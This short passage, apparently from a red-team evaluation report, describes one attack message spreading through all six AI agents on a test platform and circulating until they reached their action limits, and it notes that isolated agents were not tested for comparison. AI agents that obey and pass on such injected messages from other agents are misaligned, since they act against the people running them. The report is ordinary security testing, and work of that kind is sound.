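One message spread through all six agents in the test group and kept circulating until they reached their action limits. This shows such an attack can spread on this platform with its current agents and settings. We didn't send the same message to each agent alone, so we can't say whether connecting them made them easier to fool.
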